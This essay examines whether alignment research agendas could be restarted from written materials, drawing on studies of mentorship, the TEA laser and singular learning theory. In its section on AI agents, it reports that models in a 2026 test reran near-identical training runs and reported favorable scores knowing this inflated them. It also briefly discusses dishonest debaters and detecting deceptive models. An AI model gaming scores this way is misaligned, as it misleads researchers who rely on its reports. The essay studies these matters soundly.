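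The written work is closer to a test of research taste, since students had to choose hypotheses, controls and interpretations. It suggests that a few weeks of general instruction early in a doctorate don't improve these choices much in the long run. Feldon and colleagues offer another explanation, based on earlier research in which doctoral students' experimental design and data analysis didn't improve substantially until they could use the literature and frame a testable hypothesis. If alignment researchers develop in the same order, exercises on designing evaluations may do little for someone who can't yet state a clear hypothesis about a model's behavior.

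Results are more encouraging for courses that teach practical skills. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, reports benefits over periods of less than six months but describes the lasting effects as uncertain. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (2025) reports gains from a program for biomedical researchers and notes that few courses of this kind have been robustly evaluated. Both fit the view that short courses can teach people to do a specified task, but that nobody knows how much they retain without further practice.

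### The person at the next desk

Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed the same cohort for four years in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (2019). They recruited 336 students and analyzed data from 297, again using blind scores of work the students had written alone. About 35% improved steadily, 13% got worse before getting better, and the rest stayed roughly level or declined slightly.

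This result is discouraging for anyone who expects people to pick up good judgment simply by spending years in research. It may understate how much students improve, because 57% of the scores were missing by the fourth year, and a student's proposal one year may not be comparable with their draft paper the next. Still, if half of the students at research universities show no improvement over four years, how much people learn on the job must depend heavily on which job they have.

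In their second year, students reported who in their laboratory took part in each of ten activities, such as discussing current ideas in the field or designing experiments. The study used these answers, along with measures of contact with faculty and peers, to predict which students' skills would grow. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a predictor had no relationship with skill growth.

| Activity in the laboratory | What it predicted | Odds ratio (plausible range) |
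|---|---|---|
| Postdocs joined research discussions | Steady improvement over four years | 4.2 (1.6–11.1) |
| Postdocs joined research discussions | Reaching or staying in a higher skill group, years 3 to 4 | 5.1 (1.7–15.6) |
| Senior doctoral students joined research discussions | Reaching or staying in a higher skill group, years 3 to 4 | 4.5 (1.4–14.6) |
| Senior doctoral students used the research literature | Reaching or staying in a higher skill group, years 2 to 3 | 3.9 (1.1–13.9) |

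Nothing the principal investigator (the professor who runs the laboratory) did was a significant predictor. Neither was having postdocs in the laboratory who didn't take part in discussions.

The paper describes students as over four times as likely to improve, which overstates the effect. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 25% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs stayed out of discussions. Their odds would be 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, and multiplying by 4.2 gives 1.4, which is a chance of

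1.4 / (1 + 1.4) ≈ 58%.

Students would then be 2.3 times as likely to improve. That is still a large effect, but the plausible ranges are very wide.

Active postdocs may also be a sign of something else, such as a well-run laboratory or one that attracts better students. The result for professors is even harder to interpret because nearly every professor presumably joins their laboratory's discussions, which would leave few students whose professors don't join in for comparison. A professor who hires good postdocs and gets them talking to students also deserves some of the credit.

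The students' own accounts support the idea that they learn a lot from people slightly ahead of them. About half of the 82 students the researchers interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers, most often for their hands-on instruction or feedback. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, a study of students in Britain and the United States, 26 of 32 said they had learned their experimental techniques mainly from postdocs or senior students.

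If the same is true in alignment, a fellow's weekly hour with a famous mentor may matter less than the people the fellow works alongside. MATS alumni valued their peers about as highly as their mentors, but most of those peers were beginners too. Fellowships could add people with two or three years of research experience who sit with fellows and join their discussions. This would take little of senior researchers' time. Exercise-based courses could hire active researchers as teaching assistants and encourage them to talk about more than the exercises.

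Longer training also seems to help undergraduates. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* (2026) compared students in a two-year research program with students in an intensive one-year version. The two-year students had higher ratings of research skill and more publications and presentations, although they also had an extra year in which to publish. They were no more likely to enter graduate school. Both groups were in research training programs, so the study compares durations rather than kinds of teaching. A closer parallel to comparing ARENA with MATS would be to compare undergraduates who do research in a class with those who join a laboratory as apprentices.

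### Students of future prizewinners

Successful scientists often had successful mentors, but good mentors attract good students, so this alone doesn't show that the mentors taught them anything. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the effect of teaching from the selection of students, using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017.

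Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who were alike on 11 measures, including field, citations, publications, number of students and university rank. The mentors in each group stayed alike until one of them won a first scientific prize. Ma and colleagues assumed that students who chose a mentor before the prize couldn't have known who would win it, so the mentors in a group should have attracted equally talented students. The future winner presumably already had some ability that the others lacked.

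Students who had graduated before their mentor won the prize were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as students of the matched mentors. After controls for characteristics such as the student's own citations and coauthors, they were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The two groups took their first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, which suggests that employers saw no difference between them when hiring.

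In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Uzzi attributed the mentors' value to tacit knowledge. Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers and was not involved in the research, told Chemistry World that a "hidden know-how" passes from mentor to student.

Reputation could explain much of the result instead. For about ten years after graduating, students of future prizewinners had fewer citations than the other students, averaging 28 a year against 37, but they later overtook them. Ma and colleagues see these students as late bloomers whose work took time to gain recognition. But by the time they moved ahead, many of their mentors had won a prize, and a prizewinner can nominate former students and recommend them to committees. The results were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, which makes it unlikely that they chose a mentor they knew would win but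 doesn't rule out help from a famous mentor later in their careers. Talented students may also have noticed something about the future winners that the 11 measures didn't capture.

Students did better when they left their mentor's topics and wrote fewer of their papers with the mentor. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which means multiplying the odds by

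*e*^−1.5 ≈ 0.22.

Some of this may reflect career length. A student who writes five papers with a mentor and then leaves science has a share of 100%, while one who goes on to write 95 more without the mentor has a share of 5% and is more likely to win a prize. The analysis controlled for citations and number of coauthors, which would remove only part of this effect. Confident and able people may also be more likely to leave their mentor's topic.

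Even so, the finding fits the argument that a mentor's judgments are most useful early, before the mentor's biases start to limit the student. The finding is also awkward for anyone who wants a founder's students to continue the founder's research agenda, because the most successful students may be those who leave to work on something else.

Having more than one mentor might help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors went on to supervise more doctoral students themselves. When the supervisors came from very different areas, their students were more likely to have many students of their own, but also more likely to have none. The number of students someone supervises measures their academic career better than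 their research skill, and students with several supervisors may have differed from other students from the start.

These studies also compare mentors with one another, and having any mentor at all may matter less than having an exceptional one. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 mentoring studies, in which having a mentor had a correlation of only 0.19 with academic success, or about 4% of the variation between students.

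### Mathematics departments that lost their professors

The best evidence that teachers affect what students achieve comes from *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010), which studied all 690 students recorded as receiving doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Most professors were civil servants, and in April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. By the end of 1934, about 18% of mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could hardly have kept supervising their students unofficially.

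Waldinger measured each department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932. The dismissals changed this average in some departments and left it alone in others. In a simplified version of the method, the effect of losing good professors is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are students' average results before and after 1933 in departments that lost them, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the same for departments with no dismissals. The first subtraction removes permanent differences, such as Göttingen's ability to attract better students. The second removes changes that affected the whole country. The full analysis also separates the quality of the remaining professors from how many students each of them had.

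| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better professors (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had at least one lifetime citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

For an average student, a one-standard-deviation drop in department quality would roughly halve the chance of each of the first three outcomes.

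Selection can't easily explain the results, because the government chose whom to dismiss without regard to the students' ability. The results also hold when the analysis leaves out Jewish students, whose own careers the Nazis disrupted. Selection could still have played a part if strong students avoided the damaged departments after 1933, and some probably did, since German students often changed universities.

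Skill is harder to separate from connections. A student whose supervisor went into exile lost both a teacher and someone who could write references and introduce them to other mathematicians. Publishing a dissertation in a top journal is probably the outcome that depends most on the quality of the research, although the supervisor may have supplied the problem. Becoming a full professor depends much more on who knows and recommends the candidate.

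Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to study established science professors. The quality of their department colleagues did not affect their productivity, but the quality of their coauthors had a large effect. Waldinger concludes that local colleagues matter more to young researchers, who don't yet have a network outside their university. This is consistent with students learning skills that professors already have, but also with students depending on their professors for contacts.

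Mathematics is a particularly useful case because it needs little equipment. A published proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, and students in the affected departments could presumably still read the work of the professors who had left. If learning from papers were enough, losing those professors should have done little harm to the students' research. The students probably lost contacts, guidance on which problems to choose, and quick feedback on their ideas, which a library couldn't provide.

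This result should carry over to theoretical alignment research better than any of the findings from biology. But the students who lost good professors were still taught by those who remained, so the study compares better teachers with worse ones, not with having no teachers. The students also typically spent about three years on a dissertation, while a 12-week fellowship has much less time to produce an effect of that size.

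### Copying a laser from the literature

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which predates Collins's work on sapphire, is the classic case study of learning from written sources alone. It examined how laboratories learned to build a new kind of high-power gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

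None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the 12 main transfers of knowledge, four involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time, and all but one grew out of an existing relationship. Two attempts relied on information from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

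Collins later explained one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (resistance to changes in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, but someone working from a circuit diagram, which looks the same whatever the wire's length, would put the heavy capacitor on the bench and connect it with a longer wire.

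Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group could not machine them. Another group filed them roughly into shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

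The study doesn't establish that nobody can learn an experimental technique from papers, and much of the evidence against that claim comes from Collins himself.

Scientists often didn't want to reveal everything in their papers. One at the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins thought the early articles were meant to do little more than establish priority. In 2021, however, he recalled that the journals had contained very good information, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier account. If the 1974 paper is right, the failures show that bad instructions don't work, and people might have succeeded with better ones.

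The length of a wire is also easy to describe once someone knows it matters. This is what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge. By 1974 a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned the authors to check the dimensions. Collins didn't yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

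The numbers are also small. Suppose that five laboratories tried to build the laser from papers alone and all failed. If each had really had a 45% chance of success, this would still happen with probability

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The laboratories had also had only about 18 months since the announcement, and they had little reason to persist with the papers when they could telephone instead. People without that option might eventually have solved the problem with the wire. The inventors had managed without any instructions, and a British and a French laboratory developed a more advanced version within about six months of the Canadians.

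Collins chose the laser partly because it was a good illustration, and he warned that it was not typical of science. The field was new, so scientists had not learned its tricks as students, and they had to build equipment. He still believed that unwritten knowledge matters in theoretical work, but he had no way to observe it there.

### What changes when the experiment is software

An alignment researcher who wants to copy a linear probe can run the same program on the same inputs if the original team has shared its code, data and model. The code records every setting, including those the team didn't think worth mentioning in the paper. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans include the bodily skill needed to build and handle equipment among the most important kinds of tacit knowledge in scientific disputes, but software makes most of that skill unnecessary.

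In the 1970s, scientists could get some of the same benefit by buying a laser. Two Canadian firms produced them, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own, which gave it a laser but not the ability to make one. Similarly, a successful run of somebody else's code shows that a newcomer has a working copy, and the skill becomes important only when they want to change something.

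At that point, the code can mislead them much as the circuit diagram misled the laser builders. It shows that the team read the activations from layer 15, but not whether layer 14 would have worked as well, or whether the team tried 20 layers and reported the only one that worked. A newcomer applying the method to a different model needs to know which settings matter, as the short wire did, and which don't, as the precise shape of the electrodes didn't. Unlike a laser builder, they can find out by changing the settings one at a time, which may take an afternoon. The laser study is therefore a poor guide to how hard implementation skill is to pass on in alignment, provided that the code and model are available. Some of the most relevant models belong to companies that don't share them, and newcomers who want to experiment on those still need access to people inside the companies.

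Trying to repeat an experiment can also help uncover unwritten knowledge. *Replication after Collins* (2025), an observational study of psychologists who repeat one another's experiments, finds that the work makes them reflect on the role of skill and experience, and on what should count as the same experiment or the same result. An alignment team could ask an outsider to reproduce its main result from the written materials while all its members are still available, and write down each question the outsider has to ask.

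The findings about people depend less on equipment. Waldinger's mathematicians needed almost none, and Feldon's graders scored students' reasoning without looking at their bench work. Since postdocs and professors helped with these parts of research in biology and mathematics, they probably make some difference in alignment too. The way these studies measure success may not carry over. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and their top journals are a reasonable guide to good work. But alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so publications and prizes might show only that someone has learned what researchers in their part of the field like.

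Collins ran into a related problem in his next project, when he visited physicists who were building gravitational wave detectors and realized that he couldn't tell which detectors worked. A working laser had been easy to recognize because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. But nobody yet knew whether a good detector should be picking up any waves, and the physicists were still arguing about it. An ARENA participant training an agent to play a simple game can recognize success easily, as the laser builder could. A researcher testing whether a model has hidden goals is in a position closer to that of the physicists. The researcher can copy the test exactly, get the same answer as the original team, and still not know whether the test works.

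## Which alignment agendas could be restarted from written materials

No training program has tested whether newcomers could resume an alignment agenda after everyone who worked on it had left. ARENA participants can ask a teaching assistant, and MATS fellows work for people still pursuing the agenda, so any answer must be inferred from other situations. The inference is fairly safe for implementation skill, since other groups have taught ARENA's exercises without the people who wrote them. It is much weaker for research taste and conceptual judgment.

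Newcomers could also restart an agenda to different degrees. They might reproduce its old results, which would show that they could use its methods. They might extend those results, for example by applying a method to a newer model or proving a stronger theorem. Or they might judge whether the agenda is still worth pursuing. A group could reproduce and extend results for years without making that judgment.

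### What newcomers would need

Evidence from courses, fellowships and other sciences suggests four conditions that would make a restart easier. One is that the agenda has tasks with checkable answers. Newcomers without a teacher need another way to find out they are wrong, such as seeing an agent fail to learn a game or finding a line of a proof that doesn't follow. If the only check is the opinion of an expert who has left, a new group could repeat a mistake for a year without noticing.

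The faster the feedback, the more judgment newcomers can rebuild for themselves. Any group learns how its experiments turned out far more often than it learns whether it chose good problems. Newcomers could probably recover the old group's judgment about experiments, even if nobody had written it down, but not its judgment about which problems to work on.

Working code contains the details that nobody thought to mention, which the laser builders Collins studied were missing. The equivalent for a theoretical agenda is a complete proof instead of a sketch. But code, like ARENA's course materials, needs maintenance, because software libraries change and companies withdraw the models that a team used in its experiments.

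The last condition is a written record of why the old group chose its problems and which attempts failed. Papers rarely contain either. A rough calculation shows what a list of failures could save. Suppose that *f* approaches look promising but would fail, *s* would succeed, and newcomers try them in random order. Before their first success, they will on average go through

*f* / (*s* + 1)

failures. With nine bad approaches and three good ones, this is 2.25 failures, or four and a half months if each takes two months. With eleven bad approaches and one good one, it is 5.5 failures, or eleven months. A list of failures is therefore most valuable where good approaches are rare.

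A list of failed approaches can do harm if it leaves out why each one failed. An approach may have failed because of a bug, or because the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Newcomers who know only that it didn't work may skip it even if it would now succeed.

Even an agenda that met all four conditions would need people with the right background, money to pay them and a reason for them to care about it. On average, TARA graduates gave themselves less than a 50% chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone, and restarting an agenda would be lonelier and take much longer.

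### Five agendas compared

The table applies these conditions to five agendas. The entries are rough judgments, and parts of each agenda would meet the conditions better or worse than the whole.

| Agenda | What newcomers can check | Speed of feedback | Code or proofs | Record of reasons and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Whether changing a component changes the output as predicted | Minutes to days | Plenty of code for open models | Many papers, few notes on abandoned work |
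| Evaluations | Whether a test runs and gives stable scores | Hours for scores, perhaps never for validity | Shared libraries, but some private questions | Some published threat models, few reasons for dropping a test |
| Debate | Proofs, and whether judges reach known answers | Weeks or months with human judges | Full proofs, some code | A public account of the main obstacle |
| Singular learning theory | Proofs, and estimates for small models with known answers | Days for experiments, months for theory | Books, lectures and code | Published arguments for its relevance |
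| Agent foundations | Proofs | Hours for a proof, years for a definition | Full proofs, little need for code | Scattered forum posts and comments |

From these entries, one can guess how far newcomers would get if they had suitable training but no contact with the old group.

| Agenda | Reproduce old results | Extend them | Judge whether to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Likely | Likely | Doubtful |
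| Evaluations | Likely, while the tested models exist | Likely for similar tests | Doubtful |
| Debate | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Singular learning theory | Likely | Possible | Doubtful |
| Agent foundations | Likely | Possible, but relevance is hard to tell | Unlikely |

Mechanistic interpretability is the easiest agenda to restart in practical terms, because its experiments are cheap and quick and it has more teaching material than any of the others. But many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, and more of them now settle for a partial understanding that helps with a practical task. A newcomer who had only the older papers could restart the older project competently without knowing that many researchers had changed their goals, or why.

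Evaluation teams keep some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and a team that disbands could take those questions with it. If a company has withdrawn the model that was originally tested, nobody can check whether a rebuilt test gives the same score. Newcomers could run the rebuilt test on a current model, but if the score differed, they wouldn't know whether the model or the test caused the difference.

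For debate, the most useful written material may be the description of its main known obstacle, obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments at OpenAI with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split the argument for a false claim into so many steps that the honest opponent knows there is an error somewhere but can't find it. The judge then has no good reason to believe the honest side. Anyone who proposes new rules for debate can ask whether a dishonest debater could still do this. This test lets newcomers judge the agenda without relying on anyone's taste, although the next obstacle may be one that nobody has described.

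Singular learning theory shows how far checkable answers can go. Its measure of complexity, λ, describes how the volume *V* of good solutions shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. In simple cases,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a model has two weights and its error is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The settings with error below ε form a disk of area πε, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect and the error is *w*₁², they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. The second model is simpler, and its λ is lower. Newcomers can run software that estimates λ on examples like these and see immediately whether the estimate is wrong. For a large language model, nobody knows the exact λ, and even a correct value wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

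Agent foundations would be the hardest agenda to judge from its documents. Its theorems are easy to check, but researchers mainly disagree about whether its definitions describe anything people will build. Those arguments are often in comment threads, so a newcomer who studied the Iliad notes on coherence without reading the comments would miss the objection about incomplete preferences.

### How singular learning theory reached alignment

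Singular learning theory looks like a good historical test because its mathematics was in books before alignment researchers took an interest in it. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who did most to bring it into alignment, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, 2024) that Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory with students and collaborators over 20 years. Murfet and his colleagues had been looking at it for three or four years by then, at first to understand deep learning and only later for alignment.

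Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* played a part in this. Murfet had come across the book years earlier but hadn't pursued it. He already suspected that deep learning could reach human-level reasoning when OpenAI published its work on scaling laws, which describe how predictably language models improve with size. He thought seriously about changing his research agenda, and remembered the book.

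This is good evidence that a professional mathematician can learn a difficult theory from a book. It is weaker evidence about restarts, because Watanabe was alive and still working on the theory, so readers could ask him questions, though it isn't clear how often they did. Murfet also had a new purpose for the mathematics, which the book could not have given him, so he wasn't resuming Watanabe's agenda.

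After that, the theory spread mostly through people. In May 2021, Gietelink Oldenziel's talk *Singular Information Geometry* introduced the basic definitions. A two-week event followed two years later. *Singularities against the singularity* advertised it as a way to familiarize alignment researchers with the theory and start new collaborations. The speakers included Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel, the statistician Susan Wei and Shaowei Lin, who had worked on Watanabe's theory for a doctorate. According to Lin's *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (2023), the organizers planned to stream the first week's tutorials live and hold the second week's research talks at an inn.

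The next step was Timaeus, an organization for research and research training. *Announcing Timaeus* describes collaborators who work remotely through online seminars and a chat server, and meet regularly at workshops and conferences. Newcomers to the theory therefore had plenty of contact with people who knew it.

The reasons for applying the theory to alignment also came from people. Jesse Hoogland, another workshop speaker, said in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that Murfet was the one who "really put forth this agenda". Hoogland hoped that a better-developed theory might one day help detect a model planning to turn on its developers. That use is not obvious from a theorem about the volume of solutions, so a reader of Watanabe would have had to make the connection alone.

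Some of the reasoning is now written down in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet, Wei, Gietelink Oldenziel and others. It argues that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. On this view, ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance that a widely used system is safe, and researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the model.

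A restart would need this kind of document, because a newcomer can disagree with it. They could, for example, accept that testing is insufficient and still doubt that λ measures the relevant structure. But a position paper argues for an agenda, so its authors have little reason to list the projects that went nowhere, which a newcomer would also need to know about.

### Debate and the people who proposed it

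Work on debate continued through one of the people who proposed it, so it doesn't show that an agenda can be restarted from written materials alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018, and all three later left the company. Irving continued to work on it at Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025 he co-wrote the institute's plan for using debate to argue that an AI system is safe, which included a list of open problems.

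The institute therefore had the closest possible contact with the earlier researchers, and its work continues theirs. The best-known attempt to get around obfuscated arguments, which Irving published with two DeepMind researchers in 2025, is also a continuation. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest debater no longer has to locate the error, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Someone who had read only the published work might have found this idea, but Irving already knew the problem from the earlier research.

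Experiments in 2024 by Akbir Khan and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the original proposal, are closer to a restart. They had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The group's success suggests that capable researchers can turn the written proposal into an experiment.

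Even here, the old and new researchers were connected. Some of Khan's coauthors worked at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. Author lists don't show informal advice, so their contact with the original group might have ranged from none to weekly conversations.

Neither agenda has been restarted without contact with its proponents. In both cases, the written materials were good enough for strong newcomers to build on, but the agenda's proponents were still around to argue for it. These cases are also easy to find because they succeeded. An agenda that died because nobody could understand its old notes would leave very little record.

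### AI agents as the new staff

A small group restarting an agenda today could have AI agents do much of the implementation. If the agents are good enough, the old group's unwritten engineering knowledge matters less, and the written record mainly needs to convey judgment. Two experiments from 2026 partly support this.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, additional computing credit and web access. The paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

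The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. But the scores were far below the standard for acceptance, and nearly all the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

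The agents understood the questions and proposed directions very similar to those the human authors had taken, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Criticism didn't help much either. The agents went through dozens of rounds of AI review, none of which ended in acceptance. The reviews raised many of the same problems that human reviewers did later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. For such agents to restart an agenda, the old group would therefore have to write down not only a list of promising directions but also what evidence would have convinced it, how large an experiment had to be, and when it would have abandoned a line of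 work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to restarting from a document. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked models to invent a training technique that would match SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how slow it was, and the model apparently copied techniques it already knew. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a technique that didn't improve performance.

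Epoch AI then tested models with prior knowledge of the SDPO method. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorized the SDPO paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Fable 5 couldn't match the published score even when researchers gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

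This makes it harder to argue that a written record only needs to contain judgment. SDPO has a measurable goal and a published description, so it should be much easier to reproduce than most alignment research. If a strong agent can't get the full result from the paper, the old group should also leave its code and its record of settings. The failures may also come from judgment in a broader sense, since abandoning a method after a few bad runs is a decision about when to stop. SDPO is also only one technique, and other papers might be easier to follow.

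Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported favorable scores, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the numbers. If luck typically moves a run's score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, even though the method hasn't improved. A newcomer who doesn't know how much scores normally vary could mistake that for a discovery. The old group could prevent this by running its main experiment ten times before it leaves and publishing all ten scores.

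### How long judgment will stay scarce

These experiments may soon be out of date, since developers have already released stronger models than the ones that failed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Its original chart had this length doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Suppose that the doubling time stays at four months and that models can now complete tasks of 30 hours. A 12-week fellowship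 contains about 480 hours of work, and models would reach that length after

4 × log₂(480 / 30) = 16 months,

or in spring 2028. Tasks of that length with checkable answers would include reproducing most of the published results in alignment, if the data and models still existed.

Progress on judgment is harder to measure. METR had models design new evaluations, which ARENA participants also found hard to do with confidence. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are consistent if a design can be acceptable but not worth using.

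Moving from clearly below to borderline above in a year is fast, and progress over the next year could be faster. In a separate report, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that fully self-improving AI systems might be less than a year away. However, Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks with no clear check.

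Judgment is therefore probably what written records lack most now, though this could be true for only a year or two. It would still make sense to write it down. An AI system that takes over an agenda will have no more access than a human newcomer to conversations that nobody recorded. People will also need to check the system's decisions, particularly on questions where they may not want to rely on a model's answer, such as whether a method can catch a deceptive model. They could compare those decisions with a dated record of human judgment.

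Researchers could hide part of a project's record to test how much judgment newcomers can learn from it. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tried something similar by giving models safety papers with parts hidden. A commenter objected that the models had seen many of the papers in training, and that Anthropic's Fable could recall details of the commenter's own paper. The author admitted reporting the wrong training cutoff dates for the models. Using a group's private notes would avoid this overlap with training data. Newcomers, human or AI, could read the first half of a project log and predict what the group did next, and the second half would show which of the group's choices had worked.

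### Starting without the old taste

All this assumes that the old group's judgment is worth preserving, but newcomers who never absorbed it may choose better problems. A group sometimes disbands because its agenda wasn't working, and its members may be the least likely to see why. If they leave a persuasive account of what matters, their successors could repeat the mistake.

Some evidence supports this view. In the study of prizewinning scientists, students who moved away from their mentor's topics did better than those who stayed, although this may be because the most able students were more likely to leave. A mathematician from outside the field also brought singular learning theory into alignment. Someone who had spent those years with an established alignment group might never have thought Watanabe's book was relevant.

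But Murfet is one success, and outsiders who tried and failed are much less visible. Refine's failure to produce radically new agendas also counts slightly against the view. John Wentworth's impression was that newcomers left to themselves mostly suggest the same few ideas. These ideas aren't new, though people disagree about whether they're bad.

A successor can also inherit only part of the old group's judgment. The old group could put facts in one file, such as that a probe stopped working on longer texts, and opinions in another, such as that probes are a dead end. Newcomers gain nothing by rediscovering the facts, but they might do well to form their own opinions before reading the old ones. They would read the facts, rank the open problems and only then open the file of opinions. Where their ranking differed from the old group's, they could look at the old group's reasons. Some would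 be good, and others would depend on something no longer true, such as a model being too weak to follow long instructions.

The old group would still influence newcomers under this arrangement, because its members would decide which facts to record. But newcomers could at least form their own views before learning what the group expected them to think.

### What to write down before disbanding

A group with a month left before it closes should probably start with the materials that nobody can recover later. It can save the exact data, the trained models where licenses allow, and a copy of the code that runs on a new machine with one command. If the work depended on a company's model, the group can save the model's full answers so others can at least reanalyze them after the company withdraws the model. Private test questions need a trusted owner who will outlast the group.

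The most efficient way to find what is missing from the materials is to have an outsider reproduce the main result and note every question. The group adds each answer to the materials, and a second outsider tries with the improved version. If the second person still has twenty questions, the documents aren't ready. The group will probably find this annoying, because many of the questions will seem obvious to them.

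The failures can go in a simple table with one row for each abandoned attempt, giving the date, what the group expected, what happened, how much effort it spent and what would have to change for the attempt to be worth repeating. The last column will stay useful the longest. For example, a reader in 2028 who sees "Needs a model that can reason for more than a page" will know that it may be time to try again. Members should write their rows separately before comparing them, because they may disagree about why a project failed, and a single agreed version would hide that.

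For the problems it did pursue, the group should record which alternatives it considered, why it thought success would make AI safer, and which result would have made it stop. It should also define its main terms, with examples of what they exclude. A few lines on how "feature" differs from "anything a probe can read" could keep newcomers from spending a year answering a different question. If members could never settle a dispute, each side can write its own case.

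Some of this knowledge cannot be written down. A recording of two members working through a confusing result and arguing about what to do next would preserve a little more of it than a memo would. So would letting a newcomer, if there is one, sit in on the last few meetings. Most of the successful transfers in this history involved some personal contact, so the group should also leave a list of former members willing to answer questions and what each knows best.
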